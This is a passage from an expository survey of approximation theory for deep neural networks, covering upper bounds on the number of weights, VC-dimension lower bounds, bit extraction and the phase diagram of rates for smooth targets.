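| Steps a side, Yarotsky's estimate | 40 | 3,200 |
| Subnetworks, Yarotsky's estimate | 6,724 | 1.1·10³⁷ |
| Steps a side, corrected | 14 | 67 |
| Subnetworks, corrected | 675 | 2.3·10¹⁹ |

The corrections remove almost 18 orders of magnitude at d = 10 without changing the network's design. Most of the remaining excess over ε^(−d/s) comes from the factor d^s in the Taylor bound, which multiplies the number of grid points by d^d = 10¹⁰.

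### Removing the logarithm

The logarithm in the number of weights arises because every grid point has its own multiplication networks, even though only a few grid points matter for any given input. In *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*, Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019) removed the logarithm by first looking up the coefficients of the right polynomial and then evaluating it.

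The construction splits the grid into 3^d subgrids whose points are three steps apart, so the patches around the points in each subgrid do not overlap. A continuous piecewise-linear function can then take any constant value on each patch, and a ReLU network of fixed depth can compute such a function exactly using on the order of T^d weights. When x lies in a patch, the network outputs the Taylor coefficients for that patch, and a single polynomial network combines them with x. The final output is a weighted average over the 3^d subgrids, in which each subgrid has zero weight outside its patches.

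The lookup takes on the order of ε^(−d/s) weights. The polynomial networks add only a multiple of ln(1/ε) weights, because the number of these networks no longer depends on ε. In the example with two inputs and 40 steps a side, nine polynomial evaluations replace 1,681. The total is therefore on the order of ε^(−d/s) weights, and the depth still grows like ln(1/ε). The weights still depend continuously, and even linearly, on the target function. The theorem also covers fractional values of s.

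### Keeping the depth fixed

The depth does not have to grow with the accuracy at all. Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017), in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, reached error ε with on the order of ε^(−d/s) nonzero weights and fewer than

(2 + ⌈log₂ s⌉)·(11 + s/d)

hidden layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For two inputs this is 36 layers when s = 2 and 114 when s = 16, whatever the value of ε. Each weight takes only on the order of log(1/ε) bits to store, so the construction does not hide information in very long decimal expansions.

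The theorem bounds the L^p error for finite p, not the maximum error, so the bumps can be replaced with functions that need smaller networks. A small network of fixed size can multiply a polynomial by a function that is 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, except in a thin layer at the boundary. The values in that layer may be wrong, but its volume can be made as small as desired.

Petersen and Voigtlaender also built a multiplication network with a fixed number of layers L and on the order of ε^(−c/L) weights, for some constant c. Its size grows as a power of 1/ε instead of logarithmically, but with enough layers the exponent c/L is smaller than d/s and does not affect the overall rate. Because their network's error bound holds for the maximum error, combining it with Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk's lookup, which already has fixed depth, gives the same rate at fixed depth for the maximum error too.

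The required depth must grow with s/d. By the piece count in the previous section, a ReLU network with L hidden layers needs at least on the order of ε^(−1/(2L)) neurons for any curved target with a continuous second derivative. Staying within ε^(−d/s) weights therefore requires L to be at least s/(2d). This means a ReLU network needs more layers to approximate smoother targets with fewer weights. Petersen and Voigtlaender extended this argument to L^p errors.

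### Fully connected networks

The networks so far are sparse. Yarotsky's subnetworks run side by side with no connections between them, and the theorem counts only the connections that are present. In a fully connected network of the same width, the number of weights would grow roughly like ε^(−2d/s). Kohler and Langer (2019) showed in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression* that fully connected networks can be designed to avoid this increase.

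Their theorem has a wide version and a deep version, both for targets of Hölder smoothness s. The size depends on a whole number M, which must be sufficiently large, and the maximum error is at most a constant times M^(−2s). In the wide version, the width is proportional to M^d and the depth to ln M. In the deep version, the width is constant and the depth is proportional to M^d. In terms of the error:

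| Version | Depth | Width | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | ln(1/ε) | ε^(−d/(2s)) | ε^(−d/s)·ln(1/ε) |
| Deep | ε^(−d/(2s)) | constant | ε^(−d/(2s)) |

Both versions divide the cube into M^d coarse cells and each coarse cell into M^d fine cells, giving M^(2d) fine cells in total. A fine cell has side length proportional to M^(−2), so a Taylor polynomial in each cell gives an error of order M^(−2s). The wide network stores the Taylor coefficients in its connections. If two neighbouring layers each have on the order of M^d neurons, there are on the order of M^(2d) connections between them, enough for one set of coefficients per fine cell. The network first finds the coarse cell that contains the input, then the fine cell within it.

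The deep network instead computes the coefficients one after another, predicting each from earlier ones and adding a stored correction. This halves the exponent in the number of weights, but only if many corrections are packed into a few weights.

The gain appears only at high accuracy, because the constants are large. For d = 2 and s = 2, the formulas give these sizes:

| M | M^(−2s) | Wide network | Deep network |
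|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 26 layers of 614,400 neurons | 1,717 layers of 50,688 neurons |
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | 47 layers of 61,440,000 neurons | 165,552 layers of 50,688 neurons |

At M = 10 the deep network has about half as many weights as the wide one, roughly 4·10¹² compared with 9·10¹². At M = 100 it has about 1/400 as many. Kohler and Langer did not try to minimise the constants.

### When the derivatives must be accurate too

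When a network is used to solve a differential equation, its slopes must be accurate as well as its values. The same is true in Sobolev training, which fits a network to both the values and the derivatives of a known function, such as a larger network it is meant to replace.

Gühring, Kutyniok and Petersen (2019), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU neural networks in W^{s,p} norms*, proved that accuracy ε in the values and first derivatives takes at most on the order of

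ε^(−d/(s−1))·ln(1/ε)

weights, for s of at least 2. In effect, the target loses one derivative. With two inputs and s = 2, the main factor at ε = 0.01 rises from 100 to 10,000. For a target with ten derivatives, the increase is only from 2.5 to 2.8.

The product rule explains the change. The error of the blended approximation is a sum of terms φ_a·(f − P_a), and the derivative of such a term is

φ_a′·(f − P_a) + φ_a·(f − P_a)′.

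On a grid with T steps per side, f − P_a is of order T^(−s) and its slope is of order T^(−(s−1)). The first term multiplies f − P_a by the slope of a bump, which can be as large as 3T, so it is also of order T^(−(s−1)). The grid therefore needs on the order of ε^(−1/(s−1)) steps per side. The multiplication networks also need more layers, because each layer of the squaring network divides its value error by four but its slope error only by two, though their depth is still logarithmic.

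Gühring and colleagues also proved that an architecture that works for the whole class needs at least on the order of ε^(−d/(2(s−1))) weights. This lower bound has half the exponent of the upper bound, and it also increases when the first derivatives must be accurate.

ReLU networks can approximate a function's first derivatives but not its second derivatives. For example, x²/2 has second derivative 1, while a ReLU network with one input has second derivative 0 except at its breakpoints, where the second derivative doesn't exist. This rules out ReLU networks for some differential equations, such as the biharmonic equation, which describes the bending of thin plates. That equation contains fourth derivatives, and even its weak form, which moves half of them onto test functions, requires accurate second derivatives.

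This equation motivated Gühring and Raslan (2020) to study smoother activations in *Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Encodable Weights in Smoothness Spaces*. With the j-th power of ReLU, where j ≥ 2, a network of fixed depth can approximate a target and its first k derivatives with on the order of ε^(−d/(s−k)) weights, for any k ≤ j with k < s. Softplus, ln(1 + e^x), works for every k < s, but for k ≥ 2 the proof needs a slightly larger exponent. Softplus cannot form a bump that is exactly zero outside its patch, so the construction uses bumps whose tails shrink rapidly as the grid becomes finer. If each weight has on the order of log(1/ε) bits, Gühring and Raslan's lower bound matches the exponent d/(s−k).

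### One hidden layer with a smooth activation

If only the function's values need to be approximated, a single hidden layer with a smooth activation is enough to achieve the rate ε^(−d/s). Mukherjee and Talukdar credit this result to a 1996 paper by Hrushikesh Mhaskar, which appeared twenty years before the corresponding ReLU theorem. The bound has no logarithmic factor. Petersen and Voigtlaender note that no network can improve on this rate if its weights must depend continuously on the target function.

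A ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot match this rate in general. For one input and four derivatives, the smooth network needs on the order of ε^(−1/4) neurons, while the ReLU network, by the piece count, needs at least on the order of ε^(−1/2). At ε = 10⁻⁸, ignoring constants, that is 100 neurons against 10,000. So for this class of targets, the depth in Yarotsky's theorem compensates for ReLU's lack of curvature but does not improve on the classical rate.

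Mhaskar's method uses one polynomial on the whole d-dimensional cube instead of many local ones. For a target with s derivatives, a polynomial of degree p can achieve error of order p^(−s). A degree of order ε^(−1/s) is therefore enough for error ε, and a polynomial of that degree has about ε^(−d/s) terms, up to a constant factor. The network produces the powers of x from differences between neurons, as in the proof of the universal approximation theorem.

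These differences require very large weights. The formula in *On the approximation of functions by tanh neural networks* gives, for the cube of x,

x³ ≈ [3·tanh(hx/2) − tanh(3hx/2)]/h³.

The approximation needs only two neurons, and its error is about h² for x between −1 and 1. An accuracy of one in a million therefore requires h = 0.001 and output weights of 3 billion and −1 billion. At x = 1 the two terms in the bracket agree to about six digits, so a computer must evaluate each to about twelve digits to compute the difference correctly. For degree p, the paper's bound on the weights grows like ε^(−p/2), and in Mhaskar's method p itself increases with the accuracy. Local polynomials limit this growth because their degree stays at s − 1 however small ε becomes.

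## How is it proved that smaller networks cannot do the job?

For functions of smoothness s, most of the constructions so far need about ε^(−d/s) weights, but Kohler and Langer's deep network needs only about ε^(−d/(2s)). Lower bounds show that the first rate is the best possible when the weights must depend continuously on the target function, and that the second is the best possible when we can choose the weights in any way.

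Both proofs use sums of small bumps, the same functions used earlier to show why a fixed number of derivatives is not enough for polylogarithmic size. Each sum has one bump in each of the N^d equal cells that make up the cube. The sum stays in the unit ball if every bump's height is between −h and h, where h = c·N^(−s) and c depends on d and s.

### Continuous weight selection

Suppose the weights are chosen so that a small change in the target function changes them only slightly. Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 that approximating the whole class to accuracy ε then takes at least c·ε^(−d/s) weights, for some constant c > 0. Yarotsky applied the theorem to ReLU networks, but it holds for any model that turns W real numbers into a function, including polynomials, splines and networks with other activations.

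The topological idea behind it is the Borsuk–Ulam theorem. Any continuous map from a sphere to a flat space of the same dimension sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. For example, if temperature and air pressure vary continuously over the Earth's surface, some pair of opposite points has the same temperature and pressure.

For a model with W weights, take W + 1 bumps and consider all their sums in which the largest height, up or down, is exactly h. The possible lists of heights form the surface of a (W+1)-dimensional cube, which we can deform into a W-dimensional sphere with f and −f at opposite points. Since the weights depend continuously on the target, some f and −f have the same weights and therefore the same approximation. At the peak of the largest bump, f and −f differ by 2h, so the approximation is wrong by at least h for one of them. With W + 1 bumps, h is of order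 W^(−s/d), which gives the bound.

For Lipschitz functions on [0,1], the bumps can be tents of height 1/(2(W+1)), so accuracy 0.01 requires at least 49 weights. Linear interpolation reaches this accuracy with 151 weights, but 100 of them are the same for every target, so they count as part of the model and not toward W. The other 51 depend on the target, so the bound of 49 is almost exact in this case.

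Without the continuity assumption, one parameter would be enough. DeVore, Boris Hanin and Guergana Petrova explain why in *Neural Network Approximation* (2020). Every function in the class is within ε of some function on a finite list, and a continuous curve can pass through all the functions on the list, so a single number, the position along the curve, selects an approximation. This is useless in practice because a tiny error in that number can change the function completely.

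When targets contain noise, requiring the network to vary continuously with the target is reasonable, but the best approximation often violates this requirement. Suppose a model can use either of two non-overlapping bumps, identical except in height, but not both. If the target contains both, the best approximation keeps the taller one, so it jumps when the other becomes taller. Paul Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt proved for L^p errors with 1 < p < ∞ that, for any continuous choice of network and any constant, the error for some target exceeds the best possible error by more than that constant.

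Even when the weights depend continuously on the target, a small change in the target can change them greatly. In *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation*, Cohen, DeVore and colleagues (2020) therefore required both the map from target to weights and the map from weights to function to be Lipschitz. Lipschitz maps are continuous, so the 1989 bound applies to these methods too.

The lookup construction of Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk selects its weights continuously and uses on the order of ε^(−d/s) of them, so this order of growth is optimal under continuous weight selection.

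### Producing every pattern of bumps

If continuity is not assumed, a lower bound has to use the structure of the network. The standard argument turns the network into a classifier that outputs yes when the network's output exceeds a threshold and no otherwise. An architecture shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling them yes or no, some choice of weights produces those labels. Its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

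Yarotsky's proof places either a bump of height h or nothing in each of the N^d cells. Suppose that one architecture can approximate all the resulting functions to accuracy h/3. At the centre of a cell with a bump, the output is at least 2h/3, while at the centre of an empty cell it is at most h/3. With the threshold at h/2, the network answers yes exactly where there is a bump. The architecture can therefore produce every pattern of answers at the N^d centres, so its VC dimension is at least N^d. Setting ε = h/3 and h = c·N^(−s) gives

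VC dimension ≥ (c/(3ε))^(d/s).

A ceiling on the VC dimension in terms of W now gives a lower bound on W.

### Ceilings on the VC dimension

We can bound the number of points a network can shatter by counting polynomials. Consider m input points and a network with W weights and U neurons. At each point, every neuron is either active or outputs zero, which allows at most 2^U combinations. For a fixed combination, the input to each ReLU and the network's output are polynomials in the weights, of degree at most L + 1. There are at most m(U+1)2^U such polynomials, and their signs determine how the network classifies every point. By a 1968 theorem of Hugh Warren, K polynomials of degree D in W variables have at most (4eDK/W)^W sign patterns. A network that shatters the m points must produce at least 2^m sign patterns. Taking logarithms then shows that m is at most of order W·U.

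Every neuron has a bias, so U is at most W and the ceiling is at most of order W². Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum had already established the W² ceiling in 1995. Combined with the bumps, it requires W² to be at least of order ε^(−d/s), and therefore

W ≥ c′·ε^(−d/(2s))

for some constant c′ > 0.

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves two upper bounds on the VC dimension, one of order W·U and one of order W·L·log W. The proof of the second bound counts sign patterns one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies the count by a factor whose exponent is at most W, so the total exponent over L layers is at most about W·L.

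This ceiling gives a much stronger bound for networks of limited depth. If L grows no faster than ln(1/ε), then W must be at least of order ε^(−d/s)/ln²(1/ε). Yarotsky's 2017 version had ln³(1/ε) in the denominator because it used an older ceiling of order L²·W·ln W. At these depths, discontinuous weight selection can therefore reduce the required W by a factor of at most a power of ln(1/ε).

The ceiling on VC dimension depends on the activation. For step neurons, it is of order W·log W at any depth. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) describes a specially designed activation that gives networks with only d + 1 hidden neurons infinite VC dimension. The VC argument gives no bound for these networks, but the 1989 theorem still applies. Since their number of weights is fixed, the theorem implies that the weights cannot depend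 continuously on the target at high accuracy.

### A case with numbers

For Lipschitz functions of four inputs and ε = 0.01, we can divide the domain into 24 cells per side, and each cell has room for a cone of slope 1 and height 1/48. The argument works for any error below half that height, which is 1/96, or just over 0.01. An architecture that can approximate every function in the class to within ε must therefore shatter 24⁴ = 331,776 points.

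Bartlett and colleagues' theorem has explicit constants. For a network with three hidden layers of 62 neurons, which has 8,185 weights, it limits the VC dimension to about 322,000, so that network is too small. A network with 74 hidden layers of 10 neurons has slightly fewer weights, 8,091, but its limit is about 6.9 million. The argument therefore doesn't rule out the deeper network, though it may still be too small.

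The constants in such bounds usually depend on the number of inputs, d, so it is unclear how fast the bounds grow with d. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) resolves this for networks whose activation is a power of ReLU, using bumps that are products of d one-dimensional bumps with values between 0 and 1. A derivative of order at most s affects at most s of these factors, so the permitted height of the product doesn't shrink as d grows. The lower bound on the number of weights therefore grows exponentially with d at any sufficiently small fixed ε.

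### The gap in 2017

The lower bounds available in 2017 depended on what the network was allowed to do:

| Weight selection | Depth | Weights needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | any | ε^(−d/s) |
| Any | at most of order ln(1/ε) | ε^(−d/s)/ln²(1/ε) |
| Any | any | ε^(−d/(2s)) |

Yarotsky's construction uses ε^(−d/s)·ln(1/ε) weights, which nearly matches the lower bounds in the first two rows. In the last row, there was a large gap between the construction and the lower bound. For four inputs, two derivatives and ε = 10⁻⁴, the construction's exponent d/s gives 10⁸ weights, while the lower bound's exponent d/(2s) gives 10⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms.

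A tighter upper bound on VC dimension could not raise the lower bound on network size enough to close this gap, because Bartlett and colleagues constructed ReLU networks with VC dimension at least a constant times W·L·log(W/L), which is of order W² when the depth is proportional to the number of weights. But approximating a whole class of functions is harder than shattering one convenient set of points, because the network must also be accurate everywhere between the points. It therefore remained open whether very deep networks could approximate the whole class with far fewer weights than there are bumps.

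Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, showed that if a network's error for Lipschitz functions falls like W^(−p), with p between 1/d and 2/d, its depth L must grow with the number of weights W. By the 1989 theorem, the weights must also depend discontinuously on the target. The architecture must shatter on the order of W^(pd) points, so W·L·ln W must be at least of that order, and L must grow at least like W^(pd−1)/ln W. At p = 2/d, this makes the depth almost proportional to W. Yarotsky also constructed networks that reach this error rate, which closed the gap for Lipschitz functions.

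### When the architecture may depend on the target

The VC argument applies to one architecture at a time. If we can choose a new architecture for each target, a lower bound must rule out all small architectures at once. Yarotsky did this by embedding them in a single larger one. Every network with m neurons fits into a network with m layers of m neurons and all possible connections between layers, with the unneeded weights set to zero. The larger network has on the order of m⁴ weights. Some function in the class requires at least order ε^(−d/(2s)) weights, so m must be at least of order ε^(−d/(8s)).

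A smaller enclosing network gives a better exponent than d/(8s). It is a chain of m neurons in which each neuron receives the original inputs and the outputs of all earlier neurons. The chain also contains every network with m neurons, but it has only about m²/2 weights. The ceiling W·U is then of order m³, which raises the exponent to d/(3s).

In both versions, the hard function may change with ε. To obtain a single function that remains hard, Yarotsky added hard functions f₁, f₂, … with rapidly shrinking coefficients a₁, a₂, …. At a suitable accuracy ε_k, all terms after the k-th add up to at most ε_k. Suppose small networks could approximate every function in the class at high accuracy. One would approximate the full sum, and another the terms before the k-th. Their difference would then approximate a_k·f_k with too few neurons, a contradiction. This step weakens the exponent slightly,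 from d/(8s) to the d/(9s) mentioned earlier.

For some explicit functions, a VC argument gives a bound directly. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) applies one to the selection function, which looks up a bit in a table. Some of the function's input bits hold the table, and others hold the address of the bit to look up. Fixing the table bits changes only the network's biases, so a network that computes the function can produce every pattern of answers on the addresses through its biases alone. With one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, this requires at least on the order of n/log n neurons, where n measures the size of the input.

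The 1989 theorem concerns only the worst function in a class. *Deep Network with Approximation Error Being Reciprocal of Width* (2020) notes that small networks with continuously chosen weights might still approximate most functions of practical interest.

### Average errors and larger classes

The VC argument uses the network's output only at the centres of the cells. A network can be wrong at all these points and still have a small L^p error, because the points have no volume. Siegel (2024), in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, extended the argument to L^p errors by moving the points.

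For an architecture of VC dimension n, Siegel places a bump, pointing up or down, in each of about 10n cells. The architecture can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible sign patterns, so some pattern differs in at least a tenth of the cells from every pattern the architecture can produce.

Shifting all the test points by the same amount within their cells doesn't change the set of patterns the network can produce, because changing the biases in the first layer shifts the whole function. At every position, the network's output therefore has the wrong sign in at least a tenth of the cells, where the error is at least the size of the bump at that position. Averaging over all positions gives an L^p error of at least order n^(−s/d). With the ceiling W², this is at least of order W^(−2s/d), the same order as for the maximum error.

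Siegel's bound also covers Sobolev classes that limit only an average of the derivatives instead of their maximum, and Besov classes, which measure smoothness on a finer scale. The rescaled bumps belong to all these classes, so the same proof works for each. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (2022) uses a method that applies more widely, but according to Siegel its bounds are weaker by logarithmic factors.

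### When only some of the weights depend on the target

*Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (Zhang, 2026) considers networks with P weights in which only M numbers may depend on the target. Each weight is a fixed weighted sum of these M numbers plus a fixed constant. The polynomials in the VC argument then have only M variables, so the upper bound on the VC dimension falls from order P·U to order M·U, which is at most M·P.

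For Hölder functions with exponent α, Zhang proved that the error is at least of order (M·P)^(−α/d) when M is at most P, and constructed networks that achieve this order once M is at least 4 and P is large enough. Doubling P, the size of the fixed network, therefore improves the error bound as much as doubling M, the number of values that depend on the target. Even with M = 4, the error tends to zero as P grows. This would be impossible under continuous selection, because the 1989 theorem limits the accuracy that four numbers can achieve, however large the rest of the network is.

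## Can greater depth reduce the number of weights further?

Very deep ReLU networks can reach an error of order W^(−2s/d), the best rate the lower bounds allow. For a given accuracy, they need about the square root of the number of weights that the standard construction needs. They store many values in the digits of a single weight and use their layers to extract those digits.

### Reusing a store of shapes

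The first sign of a gain came from networks whose architecture depends on the target. For a Lipschitz function f on [0,1], Yarotsky interpolated f at the ends of T equal intervals and then corrected the interpolation inside each interval. The difference between f and its interpolation is zero at both ends of every interval, and its slope is at most 2. We can stretch an interval to length 1, scale the height in proportion, and divide the interval into m steps. If we then round the difference to multiples of 2/m, it rises by 2/m, falls by 2/m or stays level at each step, so at most 3^m shapes are possible. For m = 5 there are only 51, because most of the 243 sequences of steps do not return to zero.

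The network computes each shape once, however many intervals use it. Its connections link each interval to the right shape, so the wiring encodes the information about f. The error is at most 2/(Tm), and the network has on the order of T + m·3^m weights. Yarotsky set m to about half the base-3 logarithm of 1/ε, and T to 2/(mε). At ε = 10⁻⁸, m is 9 and T is about 22 million, while m·3^m is only 177,147. These choices give the total of order 1/(ε ln(1/ε)) mentioned earlier. The idea goes back to Claude Shannon's 1949 proof that about 2^n/n logic gates are enough for any Boolean function of n inputs.

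In *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks*, Yarotsky (2017) obtained the same gain from a fixed architecture with five neurons in every layer. At depth L, its error is at most c/(L ln L) for some constant c. The subnetworks for the different shapes are stacked one after another, while one row of neurons passes the input forward and another adds up the subnetworks' outputs. A shape that many intervals use takes up many layers, but the total number of layers is the same for every f. A small change in f can move an interval from one shape to another, which shifts the later subnetworks and changes their weights abruptly. With continuous weight selection the error would be at least of order 1/L, so discontinuous selection reduces it by a factor of at least order ln L.

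### Storing increments as digits

Bit extraction improves the exponent itself. Peter Bartlett, Vitaly Maiorov and Ron Meir introduced it in 1998 to construct networks with a large VC dimension, and Yarotsky adapted it to approximation in 2018.

We can approximate a Lipschitz function f on [0,1] to within ε = 10⁻⁴ by dividing the interval into 10,000 steps, rounding f at each grid point to the nearest multiple of 10⁻⁴, and joining the rounded values with straight lines. Rounding and interpolation each contribute at most half of the allowed error. Over one step f changes by at most 10⁻⁴, so the rounded value falls by 10⁻⁴, stays the same or rises by 10⁻⁴, which we can write as the digits 0, 1 and 2.

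We group the fine steps into 100 coarse patches of 100 steps each. For each patch, one weight holds the rounded value at the start, and a second, the encoding weight, holds the 100 digits as the base-3 number 0.b₁b₂…b₁₀₀. These 200 weights store the function, whereas plain interpolation needs 5,000 neurons. A ternary digit carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so each encoding weight needs about 160 bits. A double-precision number has 53 significant bits, enough for 33 ternary digits.

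### Reading the digits

For an input x, the network first looks up the starting value and the encoding weight z of the patch that contains x. It then extracts the digits of z one at a time. The whole part of 3z is the first digit, and subtracting it leaves the remaining digits for the next step. For example, tripling 0.201 in base 3 gives 2.01, so the first digit is 2 and 0.01 remains. Tripling again gives 0.1, so the second digit is 0, and a third tripling gives 1, the last digit. These digits mean that f rises, falls and then stays level.

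The whole part of a number y jumps at y = 1 and y = 2, and a ReLU network cannot jump. It can use steep ramps instead:

(1/δ)·[σ(y − 1 + δ) − σ(y − 1) + σ(y − 2 + δ) − σ(y − 2)].

For y between 0 and 3, this expression equals the integer part of y except on the two ramps, which have width δ and end at 1 and 2. If z has k ternary digits, then 3z is a multiple of 3^(−(k−1)), so it cannot lie strictly between 1 − 3^(−(k−1)) and 1, or in the corresponding gap below 2. A ramp of width δ = 3^(−k) therefore never causes an error. With 100 digits, δ is about 2·10⁻⁴⁸.

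As the digits emerge, the network adds up the increments. Let u_t(x) be a function that is 0 to the left of step t, rises to 1 across it and stays at 1 to the right. The output is

starting value + 10⁻⁴·[(b₁ − 1)u₁(x) + … + (b₁₀₀ − 1)u₁₀₀(x)].

The network can compute these products exactly. If u is between 0 and 1 and v is −1, 0 or 1, then

uv = σ(u + v − 1) + σ(−u − v) − σ(−v).

Each digit takes a fixed number of layers and weights, and the network uses the same layers for every patch. With N patches, it needs on the order of N weights to do the lookup and 1/(εN) to read the digits. The sum N + 1/(εN) is smallest at N = ε^(−1/2), which is 100 in the example. The total number of weights therefore grows like ε^(−1/2), compared with 1/ε for interpolation.

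This simplified version fails near the boundaries between patches, where the lookup has to change from one encoding weight to the next. Because a ReLU network is continuous, the lookup passes through intermediate numbers whose digits don't encode anything. Yarotsky avoided this with overlapping patches, split into three subgrids as in the lookup construction described earlier. Here the network first interpolates f at the coarse grid points, and each subgrid supplies one part of the remaining difference. Each subgrid's patches have length 2/N, with gaps of length 1/N between them. The encoding weight changes inside the gaps, where the network sets that subgrid's output to zero. In the example, the overlap raises the number of digits per weight from 100 to 199.

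The constants in the proof are even larger. Yarotsky's error bound for a Lipschitz function of one input is 84/M with M fine steps, so it takes 840,000 steps to guarantee an error of at most 10⁻⁴.

### Smoother targets

Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk extended the method to every smoothness s by storing Taylor coefficients instead of values. Consider one input, s = 2 and fine steps of length 1/M. An error of order M^(−2) requires the value of f at each grid point to within about M^(−2), and the slope to within about M^(−1). From the stored value and slope at one grid point, the network predicts the next value as

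value + slope/M.

The old value, the old slope and the curvature of f each add an error of at most M^(−2) to this prediction, so it is off by at most three units of that size. Adding a stored correction, a whole number of units from −3 to 3, brings it back to within one unit. There are seven possible corrections, so the network stores each as a base-7 digit. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk proved that predictions of this kind are off by less than four units for any s and d, so base 7 is always enough. Each patch has a separate encoding weight for the corrections to each Taylor coefficient.

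### The phase diagram

Suppose we want an error of order W^(−p). Yarotsky, and later Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, determined which rates p are possible and what each requires. They called the result a phase diagram, because the properties of the networks change abruptly at p = s/d.

| Rate p | Weight selection | Depth needed |
|---|---|---|
| s/d | can be continuous | at most of order ln W |
| above s/d, up to 2s/d | must be discontinuous | W^(pd/s − 1), up to a logarithm |
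| above 2s/d | impossible | – |

The depth in the second row comes from counting digits. Fine cells of side 1/M give an error of order M^(−s), so the network needs M = W^(p/s), and the cube contains M^d = W^(pd/s) fine cells. If the number of encoding weights is of order W, each one holds the digits for about

W^(pd/s)/W = W^(pd/s − 1)

cells. The network reads the digits in turn, so its depth is of the same order. The VC argument from the previous section shows that no other construction can be shallower by more than a factor of order ln W.

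Reading the digits also takes a number of weights proportional to the depth. At p = 2s/d the depth is of order W, so storing and reading take about the same number of weights. At any higher rate, the layers that read the digits would alone contain more than W weights. No other ReLU construction can achieve a higher rate either, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights is at most of order W².

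For the earlier example of four inputs, two derivatives and ε = 10⁻⁴, the intermediate rates fill the range between 10⁸ and 10⁴ weights, again ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Rate p | Encoding weights | Digits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10⁸ | 1 |
| 2/3 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 4/5 | 10⁵ | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10⁴ | 10,000 |

The product of the last two columns is always 10⁸. Andrey Kolmogorov showed that specifying a function in this class to accuracy ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/s) bits. Deep networks still need this much information, but they store it in fewer weights, with more bits per weight.

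At the intermediate rates, a wide, shallow part of the network stores the encoding weights and looks up the right one, and a narrow, deep part then reads that weight's digits. At p = 4/5 in the table, the wide part has on the order of 100,000 weights and the narrow part about 1,000.

The weights depend discontinuously on f because of the rounding. Suppose f is constant across a patch, and we raise it very slightly near the grid point after the first fine step. If this pushes the value there over a rounding threshold, the rounded value rises by a whole unit. The first two digits then change from 1, 1 to 2, 0, and the encoding weight jumps by 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk expect this discontinuity to make such networks hard to train with the usual gradient methods.

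Yarotsky's 2018 theorem also covers continuous functions that are not Lipschitz. Let ω_f(r) be the largest change in f between two points at most r apart. For each W there is one architecture that approximates every continuous f to within a·ω_f(c·W^(−2/d)), where a and c depend only on d. This is consistent with the earlier result that no network size suffices for all continuous functions, because ω_f(r) can shrink arbitrarily slowly as r tends to zero.

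### The same width for every smoothness

Yarotsky proved that a simple architecture, a fully connected network with 2d + 10 neurons in every hidden layer, can achieve the fastest rate for continuous functions. In each layer, d neurons carry the input forward and one accumulates the output. Another d + 1 carry the position of the patch and the function that sets the output to zero in the gaps. Four neurons read the digits, three compute the position of x relative to the fine grid, and one does the multiplication. Since the width is constant, W is proportional to the depth L, and the error for Lipschitz functions is of order L^(−2/d).

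The advantage over interpolation appears only at high accuracy. For one input, the width is 12, and each additional layer has 156 weights. Even with a single layer per digit, 100 digits would take 15,600 weights, slightly more than the 15,001 that interpolation needs for an accuracy of 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻⁸, interpolation needs 150 million weights, while 10,000 such layers contain 1.6 million.

Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk showed that networks of width 2d + 10 achieve an error of order (ln W/W)^(2s/d) for every smoothness s, so the architecture doesn't have to depend on s. The encoding weight contains every Taylor coefficient in full at every fine grid point, because predicting each coefficient from the previous ones would require storing more coefficients, and therefore more neurons, as s increases. Writing a coefficient in full takes on the order of ln(1/ε) digits, which accounts for the logarithm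 in the bound.

### Other activations

The phase diagram is almost the same for many other activations. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk proved that networks can reach every rate between s/d and 2s/d if the activation has a nonzero second derivative at some point. For piecewise polynomial activations, rates above 2s/d remain impossible. For the standard sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), they ruled out only rates above 4s/d and left open whether rates between 2s/d and 4s/d are possible.

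Periodic activations remove the limit. If a network can use both ReLU and the sine function, its error can fall like e^(−c√W), and only one of its weights has to depend on the target. The network finds the digits it needs by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities instead of reading every digit in turn. In the example with four inputs, that single weight would need more than 10⁸ bits. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk regard the result as purely theoretical.

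### Targets that are rough in a few places

The results so far mostly assume that the derivatives are bounded everywhere. A Sobolev class can instead limit an average of the derivatives of order s, their L^q norm, so its functions may be very steep in small regions. For example, x^0.6 on [0,1] has infinite slope at zero, but the average of its squared slope is finite, so it belongs to the class with s = 1 and q = 2. Yarotsky's theorem guarantees an error of order W^(−1.2) for this function, and Siegel improved this to W^(−2), the same rate as for Lipschitz functions.

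Siegel measured the error in an L^r norm, where r = ∞ means the maximum error. Networks of width 25d + 31 and depth L achieve an error of order L^(−2s/d) for the whole class whenever

1/q − 1/r < s/d.

This condition holds exactly when the L^r norm of the tallest bump of width h in the class tends to zero with h. That bump has a height of about h^(s − d/q), so its L^r norm is about h^(s − d/q + d/r). If the inequality is reversed, the class contains functions whose L^r norm is infinite, and no network can approximate them. Siegel left the case of equality open. The theorem also covers Besov classes under the same condition.

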